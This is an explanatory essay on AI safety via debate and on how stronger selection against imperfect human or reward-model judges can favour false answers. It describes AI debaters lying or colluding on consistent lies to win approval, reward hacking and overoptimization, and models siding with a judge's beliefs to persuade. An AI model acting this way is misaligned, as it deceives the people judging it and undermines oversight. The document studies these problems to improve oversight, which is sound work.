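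*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Debates are mainly for training, and afterwards a user can ask for an answer without a debate.

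Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge likes this better because Bali is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had forgotten. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

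The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A rival can refute a liar's story with any one fact that doesn't fit it. The researchers tried this informally with photographs of cats and dogs, which they hid from the judge. If Alice truthfully says that a small patch is the cat's green eye, Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, might call it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the edges of the patch too, and Bob has to invent something else. Each player can reveal one real pixel to the judge, so Bob loses once the argument comes down to the colour of a single pixel. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post about the paper, the honest player tended to win, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

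### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable point

One of the paper's mathematical examples shows this more exactly. With figures added, the question might be how many prime numbers are below a million. The answer is 78,498, but a judge with pen and paper could not count them. Suppose Alice claims 78,500. The rules require her to say how many of these are below 500,000, where the true figure is 41,538. If she gives the true figure, she commits herself to 36,962 primes in the upper half, which is two too many. If she gives any other figure, her count for the lower half is wrong. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After twenty divisions, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

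The judge has only done some addition and subtraction and tested one number, and knows that Alice's total is wrong without knowing the right one. Bob can't use the same method against a true count. If Alice starts with 78,498 and gives correct subtotals throughout, every dispute he raises ends at a single number she is right about, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the beginning.

Irving and colleagues describe the general difference in logical notation. Let H(q, x) mean that the judge accepts answer x to question q. A system trained alone looks for an answer that satisfies

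∃x H(q, x)

or, in words, "there is an answer x that the judge accepts". With a rival who can make any reply y, it has to satisfy

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that the judge accepts x whatever the rival says. Longer debates add more replies in alternation. The paper proves that with perfect play and enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge of single answers can settle only problems with solutions that are quick to check. The researchers call this an analogy, since they do not expect practical systems to play well enough to solve all such problems.

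### What the argument assumes

Questions about primes suit debate unusually well because every statement is precise and the judge can check the last one. On other questions, the players need some evidence that neither can fake. For example, they can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

The judge must also treat one exposed flaw as decisive, even when the same player's other arguments still sound good. Irving and colleagues admit that people may find this unnatural, and that a judge might still believe a player's moving argument after the rival has shown that a duller one from the same player was misleading. The rule is also awkward when a case consists of many weak pieces of evidence, because losing one should not discredit the rest. They suggest that players state how confident they are in each point, so that a rival can attack a weak point only if the player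 overstated it.

Some judges may not accept a true reply. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may need a premise the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they leave the question of whether people reach it to experiments. A judge who still changes sides after every statement at the end of a debate would be one warning sign.

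Irving and colleagues note that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, so the players need to be about equally strong. Using the same model for both sides solves this. It is harder to guarantee that the players stay good at catching lies. Both might become honest and lose the ability to expose dishonesty, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. Training against older versions of the model sometimes prevents this.

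Softening the contest by rewarding both players when both appear honest could let them collude on a consistent set of lies, because the developers have no independent test of honesty. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but reply that a system trained without a rival can already learn to fool whatever rewards it.

### How much a rival helps

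The effect of a rival depends on how often the judge believes good and bad objections. Take the judge who approves 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, and let a rival object to everything. When the answer is false, the rival finds the flaw with probability d and the judge believes the objection with probability b. When the answer is true, the judge believes a false objection with probability f. A successful objection removes the judge's approval, so the approval rates become

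correct answers: p_t·(1 − f)

incorrect answers: p_f·(1 − d·b)

With d = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the rival successfully refutes 56% of the false answers that the judge would have approved. The truth advantage then depends on f:

| | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| f = 0.1 | 63% | 26.4% | 36.6 points |
| f = 0.3 | 49% | 26.4% | 22.6 points |
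| f = 0.5 | 35% | 26.4% | 8.6 points |
| f = 0.7 | 21% | 26.4% | −5.4 points |

Subtracting the old advantage from the new one gives p_f·d·b − p_t·f, so a rival increases the truth advantage when

p_f·d·b > p_t·f

The left side is the approval that false answers lose, and the right side is the approval that true answers lose. In this example, f has to be below 0.48. If it is above about 0.62, the judge prefers falsehoods.

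A large p_f means the judge is accepting many falsehoods, so a rival has a lot to expose. The chance of finding a flaw, d, depends on how able the rival is and on whether the error is in one place or spread through a long argument. Whether the judge believes the rival, b, depends largely on what the judge can check, so a quotation from the passage is usually more persuasive than an appeal to expertise. False objections succeed more often (f is high) when the judge distrusts any answer that someone has criticized. True answers also start with more approval to lose. If false objections succeeded as often as sound ones, at 56%, the advantage would shrink from 10 points to 4.4. Rebuttal therefore helps only if it works better against lies than against the truth, and Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it does.

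How much damage a false objection does also depends on the training method. The optimists' method of repeatedly retraining on approved answers depends on the ratio of the approval rate for correct answers to the rate for incorrect ones. At f = 0.5 this ratio is 1.33, compared with 1.17 without a rival, so each round would increase the share of correct answers faster, even though the advantage in percentage points is smaller. But if half the answers are correct, the judge would approve only 31% of all answers instead of 65%, so the developers would have to collect about twice as many to get the same number of approved ones.

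Now suppose that training makes false answers more persuasive, so that the judge approves 90% of them instead of 60% when it hears only one side. The truth advantage then falls from 10 points to minus 20 without a rival, but from about 37 points to 23 with a rival and f = 0.1. With the rival, false answers gain 13 points of approval instead of 30, because the rival still refutes 56% of them.

The rival also gains more from exposing a false answer when that answer is more persuasive. Raising d by ten percentage points lowers approval of the original false answers by 4.2 points and of the more persuasive ones by 6.3 points. Single-answer training rewards no one for exposing false answers.

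This calculation assumes that better lies are no harder to refute. If better lies also halve the rival's chance of finding the flaw, from 0.8 to 0.4, the judge approves 64.8% of false answers and 63% of true ones. Advocates of debate expect the rival to catch up because it trains against these lies. But the rival also earns a reward when it misleads the judge about a true answer, so training could raise f as well as d.

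### The first experiments

The 2018 paper includes one small test without human participants. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the researchers chose the pixels at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, and the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge now had to choose between two digits instead of ten. When any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. The players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest player could not show a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

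Early experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used passages from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues later used. They paid writers to argue for the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with supporting quotations. Judges had 90 seconds with the passage and this material, and did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they had distrusted the arguments.

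The researchers thought this might be because the two writers had not responded to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added written rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler payment scheme, judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. But these judges could also look at the passage, and no group heard from only one advocate. The experiments therefore show that arguments added little to quotations and a quick read of the passage, but they do not test whether a rival protects someone who would otherwise hear only a persuasive liar.

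Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this and got the first encouraging result with people on a realistic task. Their 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the old science fiction story under debate and relied on the debaters and on short quotations that software verified. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, where they heard only one adviser (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter.

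In one story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. One debater correctly said he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The other said he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and supported this with a genuine quotation in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance near the United States. The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer. The first debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he had taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge had also asked the second debater for the full scene of the sale, and that quotation showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice. The judge finished at 99% for the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, an adviser used much the same misleading evidence with no opponent to mention the invoice, and the judge got it wrong.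 Michael and colleagues picked this example because it shows the contrast well, so it illustrates how debate can help but not how often it does.

The overall results fit the rebuttal model fairly well. Dishonest consultants persuaded judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the 74% overall accuracy implies that judges believed about 88% of the honest ones, a truth advantage of 48 points. In debates, the correct answer won 84% of the time and the incorrect one 16%, an advantage of 68 points. A rival would have to refute 60% of the falsehoods that judges would have believed, and talk them out of only about 5% of the truths, to produce this change. The fit is loose because a debater argues for another answer as well as objecting to the opponent's.

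In 46% of the roughly two dozen debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which lowers d in the model. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, which lowers b. Better debaters and more careful judges might therefore reduce these errors, although better debaters would also be better at lying.

Michael and colleagues found no such benefit when GPT-4 argued. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. They chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, so a rival had few convincing falsehoods to expose. GPT-4 also responded weakly to its opponent's arguments and often repeated quotations.

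The result for human debaters is also less secure than one would like. The researchers added consultancy partway through the study, when the mix of participants had changed, and the difference is only just significant after allowing for variation between judges (p = 0.0487). More importantly for the question of strong optimization, the students had experience of competitive debating but had not trained for thousands of rounds against these judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a liar under more pressure to win might find strategies that no student tried, and that ruling this out would require debaters optimized much harder.

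## What selecting the most approved answer does to correctness

Even if raters prefer true answers on average, the answer they approve of most may be false. Whether it is true depends on how widely the scores of true and false answers vary.

Suppose a model is right half the time and raters score its answers on a continuous scale. Scores for correct answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for incorrect answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in one version of the example and 1.3 in another. The average truth advantage is 0.3 points in both versions.

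By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are the starting odds (here 1) multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(s). This is the density of correct answers at that score divided by the density of incorrect ones. For two normal distributions, with c for correct and w for wrong,

ln L(s) = ln(σ_w/σ_c) + (s − μ_w)²/(2σ_w²) − (s − μ_c)²/(2σ_c²)

With equal spreads the squared terms cancel, which leaves

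ln L(s) = 0.3s − 0.045

so each extra point of approval multiplies the odds of correctness by e^0.3, or 1.35. With the wider spread for wrong answers,

ln L(s) = 0.217 + 0.3s − 0.204s²

The negative squared term dominates at high scores. An answer is most likely to be correct at a score of 0.73, and above 2 it is more likely to be wrong. The last column of the table shows the reverse case, where wrong answers vary less than correct ones.

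| Score | Correct, equal spreads | Correct, wrong answers vary more (1.3) | Correct, wrong answers vary less (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 55% | 43% |
| 1 | 56% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 64% | 50% | 81% |
| 3 | 70% | 33% | 96% |
| 4 | 76% | 14% | 99.6% |

A developer who ran the usual test would hardly notice the difference. If raters compare a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, they prefer the correct one 58% of the time with equal spreads and 57% when wrong answers vary more. But the two cases separate quickly once a system draws n answers and keeps the best:

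| Answers drawn | Winner correct, equal spreads | Winner correct, wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 58% | 53% |
| 16 | 63% | 46% |
| 100 | 68% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 15% |

Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect. With a penalty of weight τ, the final odds of a correct answer are e^(0.3/τ) in the equal case and e^(0.3/τ − 0.345/τ²) in the wider case. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the model's accuracy from 65% to 77% in the equal case but reduces it from 31% to 1% in the wider case.

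With the labels swapped, falsehoods score 0.3 points higher on average and the scores of correct answers vary more. The higher-scoring of two answers is then right only 46% of the time, but the highest-scoring of a thousand is right 85% of the time. An average advantage for truth is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the most approved answer to be true.

On hard questions, an answer needs a much higher score before it is likely to be correct. If only 10% of answers are correct (odds of 1 to 9), an answer that scores 4 in the equal-spread case has a 26% chance of being right. That is more than double the model's accuracy without selection, but about three in four of these answers are still false. The chance reaches 50% only at a score of about 7.5, which almost no answer reaches. A rater who has learned from easier questions that a score of 4 usually means a correct answer will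 trust these answers far too much.

### Why false answers might vary more, or less

A correct answer has to fit the facts, which limits how appealing anyone can make it. In the question about emotion in politics, an honest argument can use only what the author wrote, while a dishonest one can invent a statistic that happens to be exactly what the rater wanted to see, or be obvious nonsense. There are also more ways to be wrong than right. If the scores of individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 around the average for their type, and those averages have a standard deviation of 0.83, the standard deviation across all wrong answers is 1.3.

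On other questions, checking limits how highly a false answer can be rated. A false proof may look fine until the rater tries the one step that fails, and a false quotation fails as soon as someone searches the passage for it. The more precise and impressive such a claim is, the more there is for a rater to check. Almost all of the top-rated answers are then correct. This seems more likely in mathematics, where one bad step invalidates a proof, than in the interpretation of a long article, where a rater with three minutes has to take a lot on trust.

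Some features raise the score of right and wrong answers alike. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), an automatic judge checked whether a system gave the right reasons for its findings. A revised prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. If style raises the scores of both kinds of answer equally, some of the selection is wasted on style, but false answers gain no advantage. Selection becomes harmful if the style is easier to use in false answers.

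### When approval is a yes or a no

Selection improves correctness much less when the judge can only approve or reject. Suppose again that half of all answers are correct, and that the judge approves 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge approves 35 correct and 30 incorrect ones. A system that picks any approved answer is therefore right 35 times out of 65, or 54% of the time.

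Drawing more answers does not get past this limit, because the judge has no way to rank one approved answer above another. Extra draws only make it more likely that at least one answer wins approval, and with four draws the chance that all of them fail is already down to 1.5%. In general, the limit is

a·p_t / (a·p_t + (1 − a)·p_f)

where a is again the share of correct answers. If only 10% of answers are correct, the same judge gets selection to 11.5%.

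In this example, catching errors raises the limit more than recognizing truths does. Halving p_f to 30% raises the limit from 54% to 70%, whereas approving every correct answer raises it only to 62.5%. Similarly, *T1* (2025) proves that when a model is right half the time, best-of-n finds the right answer more often if the checker rejects more wrong ones. But the proof assumes a checker that rejects most wrong answers, and the judge here rejects only 40%.

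*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) applies this kind of model to programs that have to pass imperfect tests. With a penalty for wrong programs and error rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on a set of short programming tasks, the best number of attempts was at most three, even if computation was free. Easy problems are usually solved in the first few attempts, so a program that passes later is more likely to be for a hard problem and to be wrong.

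The 54% limit and the optimists' figure of 99% after thirty rounds of retraining are both right for the same judge, but they assume different kinds of error. If the judge's mistakes are independent from round to round, a wrong answer approved in one round may be rejected in the next, and the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 7/6 per round. If the judge approves the same wrong answers every time, the first round removes everything the judge can reject, and later rounds leave the model at 54%.

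Asking several raters gives each answer a count of approvals instead of a single yes or no. If ten raters judge each answer independently, an answer that all ten approve has odds of (7/6)¹⁰ to 1 of being correct, or a probability of about 82%. But raters share some errors, and a wrong answer that fools all of them would also be approved unanimously.

### Heavy tails, light tails and dependent errors

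Several theorems describe what happens when selection becomes arbitrarily strong and an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an error in the judge's estimate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. They first assume that the error is independent of quality.

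The outcome then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error has a heavy tail if its probability of being large falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality eventually falls back to that of an unselected answer. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the developer is no worse off than without optimization.

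Correctness does have an upper limit, since an answer cannot be more than correct, but the example can show what the theorems imply. Keep half of all answers correct, give correct answers a bonus of 0.3 points, and add an error from the same distribution to every score:

- If the errors are normal, the share of correct answers climbs towards 100% as the score rises.
- If they follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the share levels off at 57%.
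- If they follow a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the share is 59% at a score of 2, 56% at 4 and 53% at 10, and it approaches 50%.

None of these ends below 50%. A bonus for being correct can only help an answer clear a threshold, so if errors have the same distribution for right and wrong answers, the answers above any threshold are correct at least as often as the rest. The fall to 14% in the earlier example required errors that depend on whether the answer is correct. Raters' errors probably depend on this too. Raters overrate a false answer when they miss a made-up claim or a gap, and they underrate a true one when it is badly explained or unwelcome. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of mistake to be equally large or common.

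Selecting the highest-scoring answers can also fail when the judge's errors average out to zero. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows N(0, 1). The judge scores answers perfectly if they are more than one point from average, and scores the rest with a normal error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The judge is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, yet as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the answers above it falls to zero, which is the average for all answers. This happens because only about one answer in a billion has a quality above 6, while roughly one in a thousand is a middling answer that scores above 6 by luck.

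*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error in the score is independent of it. With exponential errors, average quality rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off, which is the weak form. With errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, it rises and then falls back to where it started, which is the strong form. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality does not justify selecting more strictly than the top 49%, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

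They also construct a case in which average quality falls without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tails are thicker for worse answers. For raters, this means that they recognize most terrible answers but are occasionally completely fooled by one, and a long enough search will find it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases in which quality and error are not independent. If quality and error follow a joint normal distribution, and quality varies more than error, average quality keeps rising with the score, whatever the correlation between quality and error. Among the top answers, the correlation between score and quality still falls to zero as selection gets stricter. They call this combination benign because the answers keep improving. It is the best case for optimists,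 since ordinary answers are then a reliable guide to extreme ones. But true-or-false correctness is not normally distributed, so the result does not apply directly to questions of fact.

In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to fall on the worst answers. Selecting the most approved answer then drives quality to its minimum, and quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Which answers receive the large errors therefore matters just as much as how heavy the tail is.

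Real rating scales have a maximum, such as 10 out of 10 or 100% confidence, so their errors cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded distribution can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range it covers. If many answers get the top rating, their ratings no longer distinguish them, and the limit for yes-or-no approval applies again.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from some of these theorems that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance. The second claim seems better supported than the first. The theorems establish which combinations of quality and error lead to harm, but not how often human judgment produces them. Developers cannot find the breaking point by testing raters on ordinary answers, because accuracy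 can rise to 73% or fall to 15% with the same average advantage. They can still look for it by gradually strengthening selection on questions with known answers, but they would have to assume that other questions behave the same way.

### What happened when researchers searched harder

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human rater. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and measured how the gold model scored the selected answers.

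The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of draws. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. It has its peak at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. If the score peaked at the best of 20 answers, for instance, all of the gain would be gone at about the best of 10,000.

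Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

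Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal error, because with independent, normally distributed noise the gold score would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues later sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They conclude that the errors in the 2022 experiment probably depended on quality, although they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's own models. If they are right, the errors had the kind of dependence that is dangerous according to the theorems.

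The experiment is more informative about reward models than about raters, because it measured the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates, and treated that judge as infallible. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap between what people approve and what they want, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The same limitation applies to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion. They found that the gain over the original model grows roughly as

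√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results, which included up to 300,000 comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. More data raises the ceiling only slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so increases the achievable gain by about 41%. And even unlimited data would only make the reward model agree with its raters, including about the false answers they like.

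For a test against correctness itself, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from a model with 3 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), all with known answers. A reward model chose the winner. Accuracy peaked and then fell on all three:

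| | Reward model, best accuracy | Reward model, 512 answers | With penalty, best accuracy | With penalty, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

One of the wrong answers that won was to a problem about three people's laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 used numbered steps with an equation for each, but it halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400, so it gave the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100.

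The penalty in the table is the researchers' remedy, which they call caution. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems, then subtract its error from each answer's score. The error is larger on unusual answers, so an answer now has to be both highly rated and fairly typical to win, and the laundry answer dropped from first place to 996th. This kind of selection is called pessimistic because it assumes the worst about answers that the reward model may score wrongly. On the two harder sets, the reward model was making selection worse at 512 answers, since ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, with 11.9% and 22.1% correct.

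These results favour the pessimists' view of the tail, at least for small automatic judges. Some of the fall may be due to format, though. Yu and colleagues say that the laundry answer also ignored the required format and that the penalty favours answers that follow it, so some of the apparent improvement in reasoning could be better presentation. The penalty also relies on misleading answers being unusual, so it would do little against a common misconception in ordinary language, which is typical of what the model writes and may well be what people already believe.

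As selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, true quality can rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to Wahi's summary of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The paper derives conditions under which a decline is inevitable, and proposes "hedging", which means weakening selection to the level that gives the best true result. The two-distribution example can produce all four patterns. With equal spreads, quality rises steadily if correct answers have the higher mean and falls steadily if wrong answers do. A wider spread for wrong answers gives a rise and then a fall, and swapping the labels gives a fall and then a recovery. Wahi adds that a large error can be harmless, because a judge who gives every answer the same undeserved bonus still ranks them perfectly.

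### The measurement that would settle it

The experiments above used automatic judges, so they don't show how people score correct and incorrect answers at the top of the scale. *UniScale* (2026) reports the distributions of scores that another automatic checker gave to correct and incorrect answers, based on 105,840 answers to 210 questions. A correct answer outscored an incorrect one about 81% of the time, compared with 57–58% in the invented example. The scores of incorrect answers were scattered rather than clustered near the top, which *UniScale* treats as evidence that the checker is reliable.

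A wide spread in scores could make strong selection favor wrong answers, as it did in the example. Suppose correct answers outscore incorrect ones 81% of the time, half of all answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed, with one and a half times as much spread for wrong answers as for correct ones. Wrong answers are then more common than correct ones only above a score that about one answer in 3,000 reaches. Picking the highest-scoring answer out of three, or even out of a hundred, would therefore work very well.

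The 81% figure is the area under the checker's ROC curve. For every threshold, this curve plots the share of correct answers that score above it against the share of incorrect answers that do. The slope of the curve at a given score is the likelihood ratio there. The result of strong selection depends on the slope at the highest scores, in a corner of the curve that contributes almost nothing to the total area. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses how the ROC curve and the model's coverage of good answers together determine how far selection falls short of the best possible choice.

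A direct test with human raters would need questions with known correct answers and many candidate answers to each. People would rate how confident they are that each candidate is correct, and the researchers would record how often the top-rated one was correct. With 100 candidates per question, that would happen 68% of the time in one version of the example and 31% in the other. Forty questions should be enough to distinguish these rates. At three minutes per candidate, the 4,000 ratings would take about 200 hours. With 1,000 candidates per question, they would take ten times as long.

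Several people would have to rate each of the leading answers, because a single high score may only mean that the rater was in a generous mood. Easy and hard questions would need separate results, since the same score can mean a 76% chance of being right on an easy question and 26% on a hard one. Showing people only the answers a reward model rates highest would reduce the number of human ratings needed, but it would select answers that the reward model overrates, and people may be fooled by different ones.

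## How large the advantage is and how unevenly it is spread

Even among ordinary answers, raters may prefer a popular error on some questions, as in the optimists' example. Suppose this time that the true answer gets 30 points more approval than the false one on 60% of questions and 10 points less on the other 40%. The truth then has an average advantage of 14 points (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10), but a system that learns the most approved answer to each question separately will be right on only 60% of them. Its average approval will be only 4 points higher than that of a system that always tells the truth.

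For the same average, the problem can also be milder or worse depending on how much the advantage varies across questions. If the advantage is normally distributed with a mean of 14 points, falsehood leads on 8% of questions when the standard deviation is 10 points, on 24% when it is 20, and on 36% when it is 40.

As in the optimists' version, a system should give the popular error only if it is more than 75% sure that raters prefer it. Raters prefer the error on only 40% of questions, so the system needs a fairly strong clue, one more than 4.5 times as likely to appear on these questions as on the others.

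*Open consultancy* describes a toy case in which the adviser doesn't know which language the judge reads. The judge reads only Spanish, so a Spanish quotation supporting the right answer convinces the judge, and any other quotation leaves the judge's confidence at 50%. To the adviser, the judge seems to spot the truth at random, so its best policy is to argue for the truth every time. If the adviser learned which language the judge reads, it could lie about all the other texts without losing anything. But it wouldn't gain anything either, because this judge is only ignorant, whereas real judges are often misinformed.

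### What the judge already believes

The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* shows how much a mistaken belief can matter. The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half had mainstream views about the pandemic, and half thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges first said whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones, and then questioned GPT-4o about it over three rounds. GPT-4o could cite web sources, including misinformation that supported the false side, and the judges could not consult the sources themselves.

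The average truth advantage of 21 points in these sessions looks very different when the judges' first answers are taken into account:

| Judge's first answer | Accepted GPT-4o's case for the truth | Accepted GPT-4o's case for the falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (275 sessions) | 89.6% | 50.7% | +38.9 points |
| Wrong (173 sessions) | 74.7% | 81.1% | −6.4 points |

This is close to the invented example, and the judges with mainstream views came even closer. Truth led by 31 points in the 63% of their sessions where they started out right. Falsehood led by 13 points in the rest, so truth led by about 15 points on average. Neither lead for falsehood is statistically significant. If the true difference were zero, samples this small would often show a 6-point gap by chance, and a 13-point gap about one time in ten. The 45-point difference between the two rows of the table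 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The table separates judges by belief, but when a system gives everyone the same answer, its approval depends on the whole group of raters. If the rates in the table held for every claim, falsehood would win more approval than truth only when fewer than about 14% of raters started out with the right answer. With the rates for mainstream judges, the threshold would be about 30%. Such a system would therefore gain approval by lying only about quite popular errors. A system that can infer each person's beliefs would gain approval by lying much more often, and people frequently reveal their beliefs in how they phrase a question.

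Models may not need special training to take advantage of this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* measured language models' views on subjective questions, then described a judge who held the opposite view and let the models choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

In the COVID-19 experiment, having two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, but it did not remove the effect of prior belief. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it 87% of the time. Those who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 43% of the time, so the false side still won most of the debates in which the judge initially agreed with it. Among all judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence in their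 answer and 33% of those with high confidence.

Debate's margin over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, but the researchers' test for a difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13). The comparison may also overstate debate's advantage, because the 51 debate judges had all taken part in the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers had selected them for thoughtful engagement and well-argued answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a smaller margin, about 4 points, for claims about climate change.

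### The same experiment on different scales

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a single adviser. Some participants took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. Each question had two possible answers and concerned trivia, an illusion or a short-term forecast. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers could win a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could win one for persuading them. Another 180 people took the quiz alone.

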